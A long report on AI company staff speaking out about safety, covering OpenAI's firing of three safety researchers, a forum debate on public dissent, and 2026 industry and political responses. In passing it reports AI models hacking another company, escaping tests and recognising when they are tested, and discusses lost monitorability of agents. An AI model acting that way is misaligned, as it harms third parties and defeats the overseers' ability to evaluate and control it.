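Until 2024, OpenAI could punish former employees for criticizing it. It gave departing employees a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also barred them from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who didn't sign risked losing shares they had already earned. The company could also exclude them from share sales, which let staff of a private company turn their shares into cash.

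Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI governance researcher who refused to sign, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AI with general human abilities. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. The news site Vox published the terms in May. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not hold them to the ban on criticism, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

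Sayidali and colleagues point out that press coverage made OpenAI back down and that the law gave Kokotajlo little help. This is discouraging for anyone with a less shocking contract or a less famous employer. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also helped his colleagues more than his criticism of the company alone could have, because many of them had already signed and could now speak.

A company can also pressure critics through their shares without a special clause. Most AI employees receive their shares over several years, so they lose any unvested shares if they are fired. A stock market listing weakens the company's hold on former staff, who can eventually sell to anyone, but current staff still risk losing their unvested shares.

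### Company promises and stock market listings

Companies began to publish more of their rules in 2024. That October, OpenAI released its policy on raising concerns, which included a hotline and assured staff that they could go to government agencies. In the same month, Anthropic promised in its policy on managing the risks of its models not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic's promise is better for dissenters because it covers public speech, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep their jobs.

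US securities law also restricts what a company may say to stir up interest in its shares before and during a public offering, a time known as the quiet period. In 2004 Google had to add a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine published it just before the shares went on sale. Lawyers often tell all employees to avoid discussing the business until some weeks after trading starts.

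These rules apply to the company and people acting for it. An engineer who writes in a personal capacity that AI development should slow down isn't offering shares and is unlikely to make them sound attractive. The risk is greater for executives, and for anyone who mentions revenue, new products or launch dates. A cautious legal department may still tell everyone to keep quiet, and an at-will employee who ignores that instruction can be fired even if the law would have allowed the post.

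A stock market listing can also give staff a new protection. Sarbanes-Oxley would cover an employee of a listed AI company who reported to a federal agency that the company was deceiving investors about its safety testing. It wouldn't cover the same complaint made on social media, just as it didn't cover Boeing's auditors.

### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had criticised the AI industry's direction under their own names while they worked at OpenAI. Wang warned about the dangers of racing to build AI that improves itself. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. Mowshowitz quotes him adding that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say so.

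Their jobs also brought them into contact with outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni's push for cross-company limits on designs that can't be monitored also depended on such contact. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang had also coined the term "pacing", which "Pacing the Frontier" made popular.

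The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After The Information's article about Astra in September, OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of leaking and wanted to see messages with him on Signal, an encrypted app. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.

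About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's research leaders issued their main statement on 9 October, the day after the three researchers published a letter about their dismissal. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full. The leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said OpenAI had never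 dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details, saying they generally kept employment matters private.

OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, KJZZ reported. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

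These statements don't specify which information or policy was involved, or who did what. OpenAI also made the same general accusation against three people whose circumstances were quite different.

### What each researcher said

Tomek Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of the break-in, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal.

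People inside OpenAI had disagreed over the limits of METR's work. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Korbak believed that OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. He defended disappearing messages as ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. That defense is reasonable, since such messages limit the damage if someone steals a phone, but they also left him with fewer records to show that he had followed the rules.

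**Mikita Balesni** said that, in his exit call, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. He had argued for those limits in a written proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

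His explanation of the company's motive varied. In October he wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. After the Journal's report, he said part of him wished it had only been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

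**Jasmine Wang** said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove the access nearly a year before her dismissal, but it stayed in place, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She said she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access, and didn't share what she had read.

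OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which makes the case against Wang harder to understand. The company might object to how she used something she read, or to a matter it has never mentioned publicly. In their letter, the three mentioned rumours about a shared memo at board level and said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

### What they asked OpenAI to do

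Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They did not ask for their jobs back. They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its public promise to embed independent safety auditors in the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from those partnerships.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it while safety depends on it.
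3. It should continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts.

As part of the third, they asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". This is the most useful request in the letter because it would protect OpenAI's secrets as well as its staff. The Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, and according to the three, OpenAI was writing its policies during the work. If so, a researcher who kept following the usual practice from July could have been breaking a rule by September.

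OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz observed that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. Wang replied, "Let's see how that pans out."

### Later developments

The feared break with METR had not happened by late October. OpenAI announced it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. However, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. METR had also hired Greenblatt, who denied giving confidential information to The Information or any reporter.

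A week earlier, Anthropic had announced that METR staff would get access like that of its own employees. It told its employees to share information with them, except for categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as the designs of its models. A rule like this gives staff some of the clarity the three had asked OpenAI for, because an Anthropic researcher who wants to discuss a model's architecture with METR knows to ask first.

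On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but as members of the minority party they can't force a private company to answer.

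The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say they disclosed nothing without permission. If that is true, they were safety staff who did their jobs and also voiced their opinions publicly, and whistleblower laws might not cover most of what they did.

### What outsiders can't determine

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired all three researchers, that Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, that Wang had access to an executive's inbox, and that some of the messages to Greenblatt were on Signal. The researchers don't deny using disappearing messages, and OpenAI doesn't deny that the three had been raising safety concerns, which its leaders said they had encouraged.

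The researchers' account and OpenAI's could both be true. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, presumably apart from what OpenAI allowed METR to see. In its October statement, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which could mean using an unapproved app or opening the wrong email, even if no secret reached anyone unauthorised. If so, the remaining questions are whether the offence was serious enough to fire three people, and whether OpenAI would have fired a less outspoken employee for the same thing.

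Outsiders can't answer either question because they haven't seen the policies, the investigation's findings or the messages. Some of the messages have been deleted, so they can't show whether someone leaked.

OpenAI probably did not fire the three just for having alarming opinions. Their letter says that 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and many people who had criticised the company's course kept their jobs. It seems more plausible that managers had lost patience with staff who worked closely with outsiders, argued for giving them more access, and opposed a technique the company may have been using. The leak gave OpenAI a real reason to investigate such staff, but it would also have given the company an excuse to remove them.

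A lawsuit could reveal more of the facts. Under California's whistleblower laws, an employee need only show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. Korbak's warnings to his managers might count as protected reports if he reasonably believed that they revealed a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. His conversations with METR and his posts on X probably wouldn't count, so he would have to show that OpenAI fired him at least partly for the warnings.

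Like the three, a senior safety executive at OpenAI has disputed the reason for her dismissal. The company fired her in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that employees who stay will notice.

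### How a disputed dismissal silences people who follow the rules

Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to post a warning about the pace of AI that contains no secrets. The engineer puts the risk of being fired for the post at 1% if the company dismissed the three for mishandling information, and at 15% if it dismissed them for being troublesome. The engineer considers the two explanations equally likely, so the estimated risk is 8%. With $2 million in unvested shares, that is an expected loss of $160,000, compared with $20,000 if the company had convincingly shown that the three had broken an important rule.

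The figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI having done anything wrong. If the company had excellent reasons and kept them private, the engineer would still face what looks like an 8% risk. OpenAI may have had legal grounds for saying little, and publishing the accusations could have hurt the three further. The company also had an incentive to avoid embarrassment. Mowshowitz noted that when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, it gave him a specific reason, which made the company look worse once he repeated it.

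Vague grounds for dismissal are also likely to deter the wrong people. A leaker already hides what they do, and may just hide it better. A named dissenter has left a public record of disagreement, and a researcher who works with METR has hundreds of legitimate messages to outsiders that an investigator could find suspicious. If the company also forbids something many employees do, such as discussing work on Signal, it can find a violation by almost anyone it investigates. The safest course for the dissenter is to stop posting, and for the researcher it is to let someone else take METR's calls.

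The evidence that this has happened at OpenAI is weak. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it under their own names. Mowshowitz observed soon after the dismissals that people at OpenAI weren't commenting on them, but some may have kept quiet because they thought the company was right, or because lawyers had told them to.

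Wang worried most about what employees would tell auditors. An evaluator inside a company can read logs and test models, but often needs someone to explain which logs matter. In August an engineer might have told METR that the official summary of an incident left something out. If the engineer now asks a manager for permission first, METR may hear about it late or not at all.

OpenAI could reduce the fear without publishing anyone's personnel file. It could let an independent lawyer read the evidence and state publicly whether the three broke a written rule in force at the time, and whether other employees had kept their jobs after doing the same. The engineer with a warning to post would then better understand the risk.

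## Influence inside the company against honesty outside it

Speaking out can reduce safety researchers' influence inside their company even if nobody fires them. Many of them joined AI companies to make the technology less dangerous, and they can do that only while managers listen to them. A researcher who loses managers' trust by publicly calling for a halt may make the company slightly less safe.

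The fullest argument about this tradeoff took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. It began on 19 September 2025, when Buteau and Bagiński published *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, which urged safety staff who privately wanted an end to the AI race to say so openly. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind replied, some at length.

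### What the post asked for

Samuel Buteau and Mateusz Bagiński wrote about people who join an AI company to reduce the risk of human extinction, think the race between companies is unacceptably dangerous, and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general human abilities. They wanted these people to state that preference publicly. They wanted influential staff to press their company to allow such statements without retaliation, and to tell the public if it refused. They also wanted others who worry about AI risk to praise safety researchers who join a company and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay silent.

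Their test for the researchers is that if your colleagues can't tell whether you would prefer a ban to racing, you haven't spoken out. Saying that AI carries catastrophic risks isn't enough, because someone who says that may only want more funding, or want their own company to win.

Researchers who passed this test could keep their jobs. They would describe an international ban as plan A and their work inside the company as plan B, in case the ban never happened. Buteau and Bagiński compared this to the stag hunt, a standard game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, a rabbit is worth 6, and anyone who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Each should hunt the stag only if they think the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. If both want the stag but each thinks the other is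 only 50% likely to hunt it, they will both chase rabbits, even though a short conversation could have led them to hunt the stag together.

The comparison works only if each company would rather pause together than race while the others pause. A company that would gain most by carrying on alone would be tempted to cheat, however well the companies understood one another. Public statements might still help start negotiations, but somebody would have to check that the companies had stopped.

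Buteau and Bagiński also doubted that staying quiet preserves influence for long. They thought a company gradually narrows what an employee feels able to do, with each compromise looking sensible at the time, until someone who joined to change the company justifies staying by thinking a worse person would replace them. They asked readers how surprised they would be to end up quitting with regret, or getting along with everyone and no longer pushing for change. Richard Ngo's resignation message from OpenAI, quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, sounds like quitting with regret. Ngo had gradually realised how hard it was to contribute to the "go well" part of the company's mission of making AGI go well. But resignation messages can't show how common the problem is, because people who are satisfied with their influence don't write them.

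Buteau had put the case to several friends inside companies, and the post includes a dialogue based on those conversations. In it, Buteau argues that an employee who calls for a rule binding every company is more loyal than one who nags their own employer to accept burdens its rivals don't have. The friend accepts the logic but still expects to lose colleagues' respect, because they would react to the tone and not the reasoning.

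### Neel Nanda's case against

Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that tries to work out what is happening inside AI models, declined to do what the post asked. He had discussed his team's work with Wiblin on a podcast two months earlier. His argument rests on several premises, and people may accept some and reject others.

He thought a ban had no realistic political chance and that governments would probably implement one badly even if some important people supported it. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. He also didn't think making AI safe was so difficult that every plan short of a ban would fail. His argument depends heavily on this view, because someone who expects every other plan to fail should support a ban even at very long odds.

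Nanda also doubted that more people speaking out would change much. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous scientists in the field, had already warned the public, while the heads of the companies were not calling for their companies to be shut down. A few more safety researchers would be joining one side of an existing argument. Even if half of all safety staff spoke out, many of the others sincerely disagreed, so outsiders would still see a divided profession. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, made such a statement.

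He thought a public statement would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or annoy people at the company. He feared that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers, and thought this had already happened to some extent after several waves of departures from OpenAI and the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman. He wasn't worried about being fired, since firing someone for this would risk creating a martyr.

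Losing influence inside the company is a better argument against speaking publicly than an employee's worry about their own career, because the loss also affects other people. If a researcher's interview makes an executive suspicious of the whole safety team, a colleague who never spoke to a journalist may find it harder to get a risky launch delayed.

Nanda thought people who wanted to change opinion inside a company had better methods. They could write a memo and circulate it widely, post convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in popular internal channels, or say what they thought on the company's Slack. Most safety researchers have no public profile, so the colleagues who build the models don't know or care what they have said outside. He expected changing opinion to be very hard even with these methods, though easier as AI became more frightening.

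Nanda concluded that people who considered a ban the most important goal had little reason to work at an AI company, and that people who preferred gradual improvements should be careful not to lose influence. This leaves out the people Buteau and Bagiński had in mind, who think a ban would be best but doubt it will happen, and are working on the next best thing. They can reasonably want a ban and still want to work at an AI company.

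### Nate Soares's case for speaking

Nate Soares, who later found "Pacing the Frontier" too weak, answered Nanda in detail. He thought policymakers were confused about whether companies were really racing to build superintelligence and whether the danger was real. They looked for a signal from the people doing the work, who mostly sounded calm.

Soares saw a large difference between saying "there's lots of risk" and asking for every company to be shut down, including the speaker's own. Someone who believes the technology may kill everyone, and who works on it only because others will anyway, ought to want that shutdown. Outsiders notice when nobody asks for it and conclude that the fear isn't serious. Soares said he had heard this from several elected officials, though he didn't name them.

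He thought this mattered even if a ban was unachievable, because governments would make somewhat better decisions of many kinds if they understood how bad the situation was. As an example of how such understanding could help without a treaty, he imagined countries sabotaging one another's superintelligence projects out of fear for their lives. That example is grim, and many people would not consider it an improvement.

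His moral objection was that safety researchers were helping to keep the race going, because AI companies justify risky work partly by pointing to their research on making AI safe. If all of these researchers resigned and called the race insane, he thought, policymakers would want to know why. Nanda replied that companies could easily keep up the appearance of safety research without them. Many employees train models to follow instructions or to stop flattering users, have little interest in extinction risk, and would stay. A company could tell a legislator that these people were its safety researchers.

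Nanda's reply weakens the case for a mass resignation, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of complicity. Researchers may still be responsible for lending their names to something they think is reckless, even if the company could have found someone else. Soares also demanded less than Michael Davis's theory of whistleblowing, which requires complicit employees to reveal what they know. Soares wanted researchers to state only their own preferences, which breaks no confidence.

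He suggested that they say, in a friendly aside at the beginning or end of a conversation about technical work, that the situation was crazy and it would be better if everyone stopped. He did not want them to turn every interview into a campaign. His model was Cato the Elder, the Roman senator who is said to have ended speeches on any subject by calling for the destruction of Carthage.

Nanda thought a company might stop a researcher from giving interviews over even an aside. Soares replied that such a company would be using its researchers to look responsible, and that the researchers could probably do equally good work elsewhere. He suggested that a researcher use a first warning to explain why such remarks differ from ordinary political opinions, and to see whether senior managers backed down or confirmed the rule.

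Nanda didn't think a restrictive media policy revealed much about the rest of a company. The press office exists to prevent embarrassment and has no authority to decide whether a warning is important enough for the world to hear. The engineers who might adopt a safer training method work in other parts of the company, as do the executives who would make decisions in a crisis. Nanda is right that people across a large company don't all think alike. But Soares reasonably answered that a researcher who presses the point makes someone senior decide what the company's policy is.

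They disagreed less than the length of the exchange suggests. Soares accepted that it might be hard to find more than 50 people, but thought 12 respected employees at one company could widen the range of opinions their colleagues felt able to express. He also agreed that, for a researcher with no public profile, honest efforts to change minds inside the company were probably even better than a public statement. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about people like Nanda, who are well known and give interviews.

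Nanda's reasoning can also be correct for each researcher but wrong for all of them together. Suppose that each researcher loses one unit of influence by speaking out, and that legislators will act once 30 researchers have spoken, a result worth 100 units. The first to speak loses one unit and gains nothing, but if all 30 speak, they lose 30 units in total and gain 100. Nanda could reply that legislators wouldn't act however many people spoke, which is a testable claim about politics.

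### A vague fear

A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind who had once agreed with Nanda now agreed with Soares. This person had come to think that companies and governments avoid embarrassing subjects through a kind of herd behaviour, in which hardly anyone acts on their own beliefs because everyone is watching everyone else. People who work quietly from inside can strengthen the taboo, since they too appear to have nothing alarming to say.

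The former employee drew partly on personal experience. Speaking publicly had felt frightening at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at DeepMind, but in hindsight there was often no particular consequence worth fearing. The former employee suggested that staff look for things to say that it would be clearly unjust to fire them for, so that being fired would help the cause.

That remedy suits someone with savings, few dependants and no visa to worry about. It also assumes that outsiders can tell why the company fired the person, which they couldn't when OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in 2026.

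The former employee also cited Washington, where years of quiet persuasion mattered little once ChatGPT changed what people were willing to discuss. Another commenter pointed out that, because anyone could try ChatGPT, this example instead suggests that people change their minds when they see what AI can do, not when a few brave individuals speak.

Some people stay silent in public because nothing has prompted them to speak, not because they are afraid. Lucius Bushnaq, who called the current approach to AI research "completely insane" and supported some form of global ban or pause, had said so many times in conversation but couldn't remember ever writing it in public. The post gave people an occasion to do so.

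### Staff who fit neither side

Several commenters opposed a pause but wanted colleagues to be free to call for one. One supported Leo Gao of OpenAI in speaking his mind and thought it important that staff at OpenAI and its rivals feel free to do the same. An OpenAI employee who was happy to speed up AI development said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades was tiny. This employee opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and because computing power would accumulate in the meantime, allowing a sudden leap when the pause ended. The employee would welcome a ban, agreed in advance, on only the dangerous kinds of superintelligence.

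These replies suggest that a researcher who never calls for a ban may be frightened, or may have considered the idea and disagreed with it. Nanda likewise asked readers to consider that he might simply disagree before they concluded that his job had corrupted him.

An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable took almost the opposite position. They were about 70% confident that a worldwide halt to AI progress lasting decades would be much better than the present course, provided it also covered better chips and algorithms. The employee said so regularly inside Anthropic and had not suffered much for it, though they wouldn't expect the same at other companies. They would probably quit if large numbers of people at rival companies felt similarly, but didn't believe that was the case. This is close to the stag hunt that Buteau and Bagiński described, with one participant openly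 stating what it would take for them to cooperate.

Another commenter had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and now thought it premature. They argued that calling for a pause too early could use up political support that would be more valuable later, when there would be better evidence of AI misbehaving and AI systems could do some of the safety research during the pause. They also thought a promise to stop under certain conditions would be easier to win than an immediate halt. One of the post's defenders replied that experts can say a coordinated stop would be better than a race and leave politicians to judge when to act. The defender gave the example of the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which remained useful long after its launch.

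### When silence becomes suspicious

Buteau and Bagiński wanted people outside the companies to reward speech and distrust silence. One commenter who supported frank speech said that nobody should feel pushed into sounding more extreme than they were, but thought the field was a long way from having that problem. Another replied that this was only because no such norm existed yet. This second commenter said that once it did, people would be pressured to make statements they didn't believe, and thought this had already happened with statements about social justice.

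The argument then became heated. One critic called the proposal an attempted threat. A defender answered that losing respect for someone, such as a person who takes all the pizza at a conference, isn't the same as threatening them, and that nobody is owed maximum respect. The defender added that the aim had never been to make people say things they didn't believe.

An example with invented figures illustrates both sides' worries. Suppose that 40 of 100 safety researchers would prefer a ban. If fear keeps most of them quiet and only 10 say so, a legislator who counts statements will badly underestimate support. If everyone in the field distrusts silence, perhaps all 40 will speak, but so will 15 others who want to keep their friends. The legislator then counts 55 statements and can't tell which are insincere, so each one is weaker evidence. That count is still closer to the true 40 than 10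 is, but with more pressure it might not be.

Researchers might then lose some respect from colleagues if they called for a ban, and from friends outside the company if they didn't. The safest statement would be one vague enough to satisfy both groups, which would tell a legislator very little.

Gao's comment was ambiguous in this way. He wrote that racing to build superintelligence "before we know how to make it not kill everyone" seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Many readers thanked him. Nanda, who knew that Gao's real views were stronger, thought the wording was so mild that someone who expected the safety problem to be solved in time could agree with it. Another reader thought it plainly meant that companies should not be racing now. Hashim, in *The UN can take on AI without Trump*, introduced the quotation by saying that Gao thought the industry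 "should probably stop", which is firmer than anything Gao wrote in the comment.

### Where they disagree about facts, and where about values

Most of Nanda's premises are predictions. Evidence could change his mind or Soares's about whether a ban can pass, how many employees would publicly support one, whether executives punish safety teams for embarrassing headlines, and whether memos work. Some of that evidence is hard to get. An executive who has stopped trusting the safety team may stop inviting it to meetings, and neither the team nor anyone outside will know that an interview was the reason. One commenter asked Nanda how likely such a reaction was and whether anyone would be able to see it. He answered only that it was a matter of degree.

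Nanda and Soares would still have disagreed if they had agreed on every prediction. Nanda considered it normal professional behaviour for people who represent a large company to hold some things back, and thought the benefits justified the false impression this might give some listeners. Soares thought the false impression was much harder to justify when the subject was everyone's survival and the people misled were those who might prevent a disaster. On a stricter view, hiding a belief is a form of lying when you know that others will end up believing something false.

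A researcher who can't say what they think about the race could take a sensible position between these by refusing questions about it, or by saying openly that their employer limits what they can discuss. Listeners would then at least know something was missing. Declining to give an opinion on a ban is different from giving an interview whose cheerful tone suggests everything is under control.

### How the predictions turned out

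Nanda's figure of 50 has not clearly been proved wrong. More than 1,100 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" ten months later, but signing was a much weaker act than the one he had in mind. As Mowshowitz noted, the signatories asked for preparation and not yet for any change of pace. They also took little risk at some companies. Altman, for example, said on a podcast on launch day that it might be necessary to slow development, as Gold reported. By September, according to The Irish Times, some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

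Nobody seems to have counted the employees who have publicly asked everyone, including their own company, to stop. The best-known statements of September 2026 mostly expressed fear or asked companies to slow down. Nanda has since said publicly that there is at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That is consistent with what he wrote in 2025, when he objected to campaigning for a ban and said DeepMind staff could already be fairly open about the danger.

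His prediction that extra voices would hardly matter held up less well. Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, reached a bigger audience than far more senior people had. Fortune (2026) attributed this largely to timing. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres weren't yet a political issue, so his warning had no public anger to build on. This partly supports the commenter who thought that events, rather than brave individuals, change minds. But the Hugging Face break-in had been public knowledge for seven weeks when Coxon resigned, so it seems that the event made people ready to listen but someone still had to speak out.

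A ban remains as distant as Nanda expected, but a coordinated slowdown became respectable faster than his comments implied. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a global pause and promised to organise discussions with policymakers and other companies, though Futurism wondered whether this was another attempt to look safety-minded. In September Altman and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down, while President Trump dismissed the industry's call for regulation as a "hoax" (Abraham and Kalia, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*). A researcher who supported only what looked feasible in 2025 might not have backed a slowdown, which three chief executives endorsed a year later.

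The evidence on punishment differs between companies. In 2025 Soares guessed that researchers could say such things and keep working at Anthropic, and posts by Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks support his guess. Gao's comment reached a newsletter, and he was still at OpenAI the following July. At DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch spoke out while still employed there, but Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher who left in July 2026, did not publicise his fear that AI could kill everyone until September. He may have felt freer after leaving, or he may have been responding to Coxon, as others were.

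OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to interpret. It counts against Nanda's confidence that companies are too sensible to create martyrs, though it doesn't show that OpenAI fires people for their opinions. One commenter had warned Nanda that he was giving companies too much credit, and he conceded that OpenAI was more likely than most to make this mistake.

The dismissals also cast doubt on his idea that working through internal channels is safer. Mikita Balesni had argued his case to senior people at OpenAI before it fired him, reportedly over his contacts with outsiders. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring kept the matter inside the company, but the tests went ahead.

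Internal pressure and public statements may work better together than either does alone. The Irish Times reported that after Coxon's posts, employees at several companies urged their executives to pause, and Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Those employees used the internal channels Nanda had recommended, after a public resignation had made the subject much easier to raise.

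## What has changed after staff spoke out

Four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive published an essay calling for slower progress in AI. The leaders of three rival companies agreed with it the same day, and members of Congress from both parties were already demanding new rules. Coxon and the staff who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July were probably not the only cause. OpenAI's models had hacked another company that summer, executives had been talking about slowing down since June, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

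### How to tell whether dissent made a difference

Timing is the easiest evidence to find, but it can mislead when companies make many announcements. Suppose AI companies make a major safety announcement once a fortnight on average, at random times. There is then about a 25% chance of at least one in the four days after any given resignation, even if the resignation has no effect. If they made such announcements only twice a year, the chance would be about 2%, and an announcement that soon after a resignation would be much stronger evidence that the resignation had an effect.

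Some changes that look like responses to staff dissent also began before it. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, The Straits Times reported. The legislature had already passed the bill, so Coxon could have influenced at most the governor's signature.

People's stated reasons are more informative, but people also have motives for what they say. An executive who admits giving way to staff invites more pressure, and a senator may cite a famous resignation in support of a bill drafted months earlier. The wording of a response can help, because a phrase that only the dissenters had been using is unlikely to appear there by coincidence. Comparing similar episodes also helps. If two groups of staff give much the same warning and only one gets a response, something else that differed between the two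 occasions probably explains why.

### The reasons people gave

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main reasons given | Was staff dissent one of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | OpenAI and Anthropic back the idea of pacing | AI progress may become too fast to manage | Yes, they were answering the petition |
| 9–11 September | Lawmakers from both parties call for new rules | Loss of control over AI, and the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, according to press reports |
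| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress | Faster self-improvement, and the break-in | No, but he linked to the petition |
| 12 September | Sam Altman promises access for outside evaluators | Agreement with Amodei | No |
| 14 September | President Trump calls fears of AI a "hoax" | Disbelief at industry leaders' calls for regulation | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Safety and public trust | No |
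| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | Better security and alignment | Not among the reported reasons |

In July the companies were plainly responding to their staff. But Anthropic's statement of support, which Mowshowitz reprints, also cited the company's own research from June. Neither company promised to change what it was doing. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A month later, on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan.

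Both companies paused some training that summer. Just after describing the petition, Nolan wrote that they did so "partly in response to this", but "this" could equally mean the wider alarm about AI models hacking their way out of tests. The companies paused while they investigated those incidents, which would have been reason enough without the petition.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives a similar reason for a pause at OpenAI. The company found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, so it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The testers reported that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested, but OpenAI still released it.

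### Why Congress listened to Coxon

Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, judged the reaction in Congress broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. It included lawmakers who don't often engage forcefully with AI policy. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, asked the Speaker of the House to convene a special session on AI. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that funds federal agencies, called for new rules, as did Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, two possible presidential candidates. Democrats led the response, and a smaller number of Republicans joined.

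Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, called the outpouring from AI workers "a wake-up call to the Congress and our government" in an interview reported by The Irish Times. This is the clearest case of a politician crediting staff, but it may not show that they changed his mind, since a politician who already wanted regulation would say the same thing.

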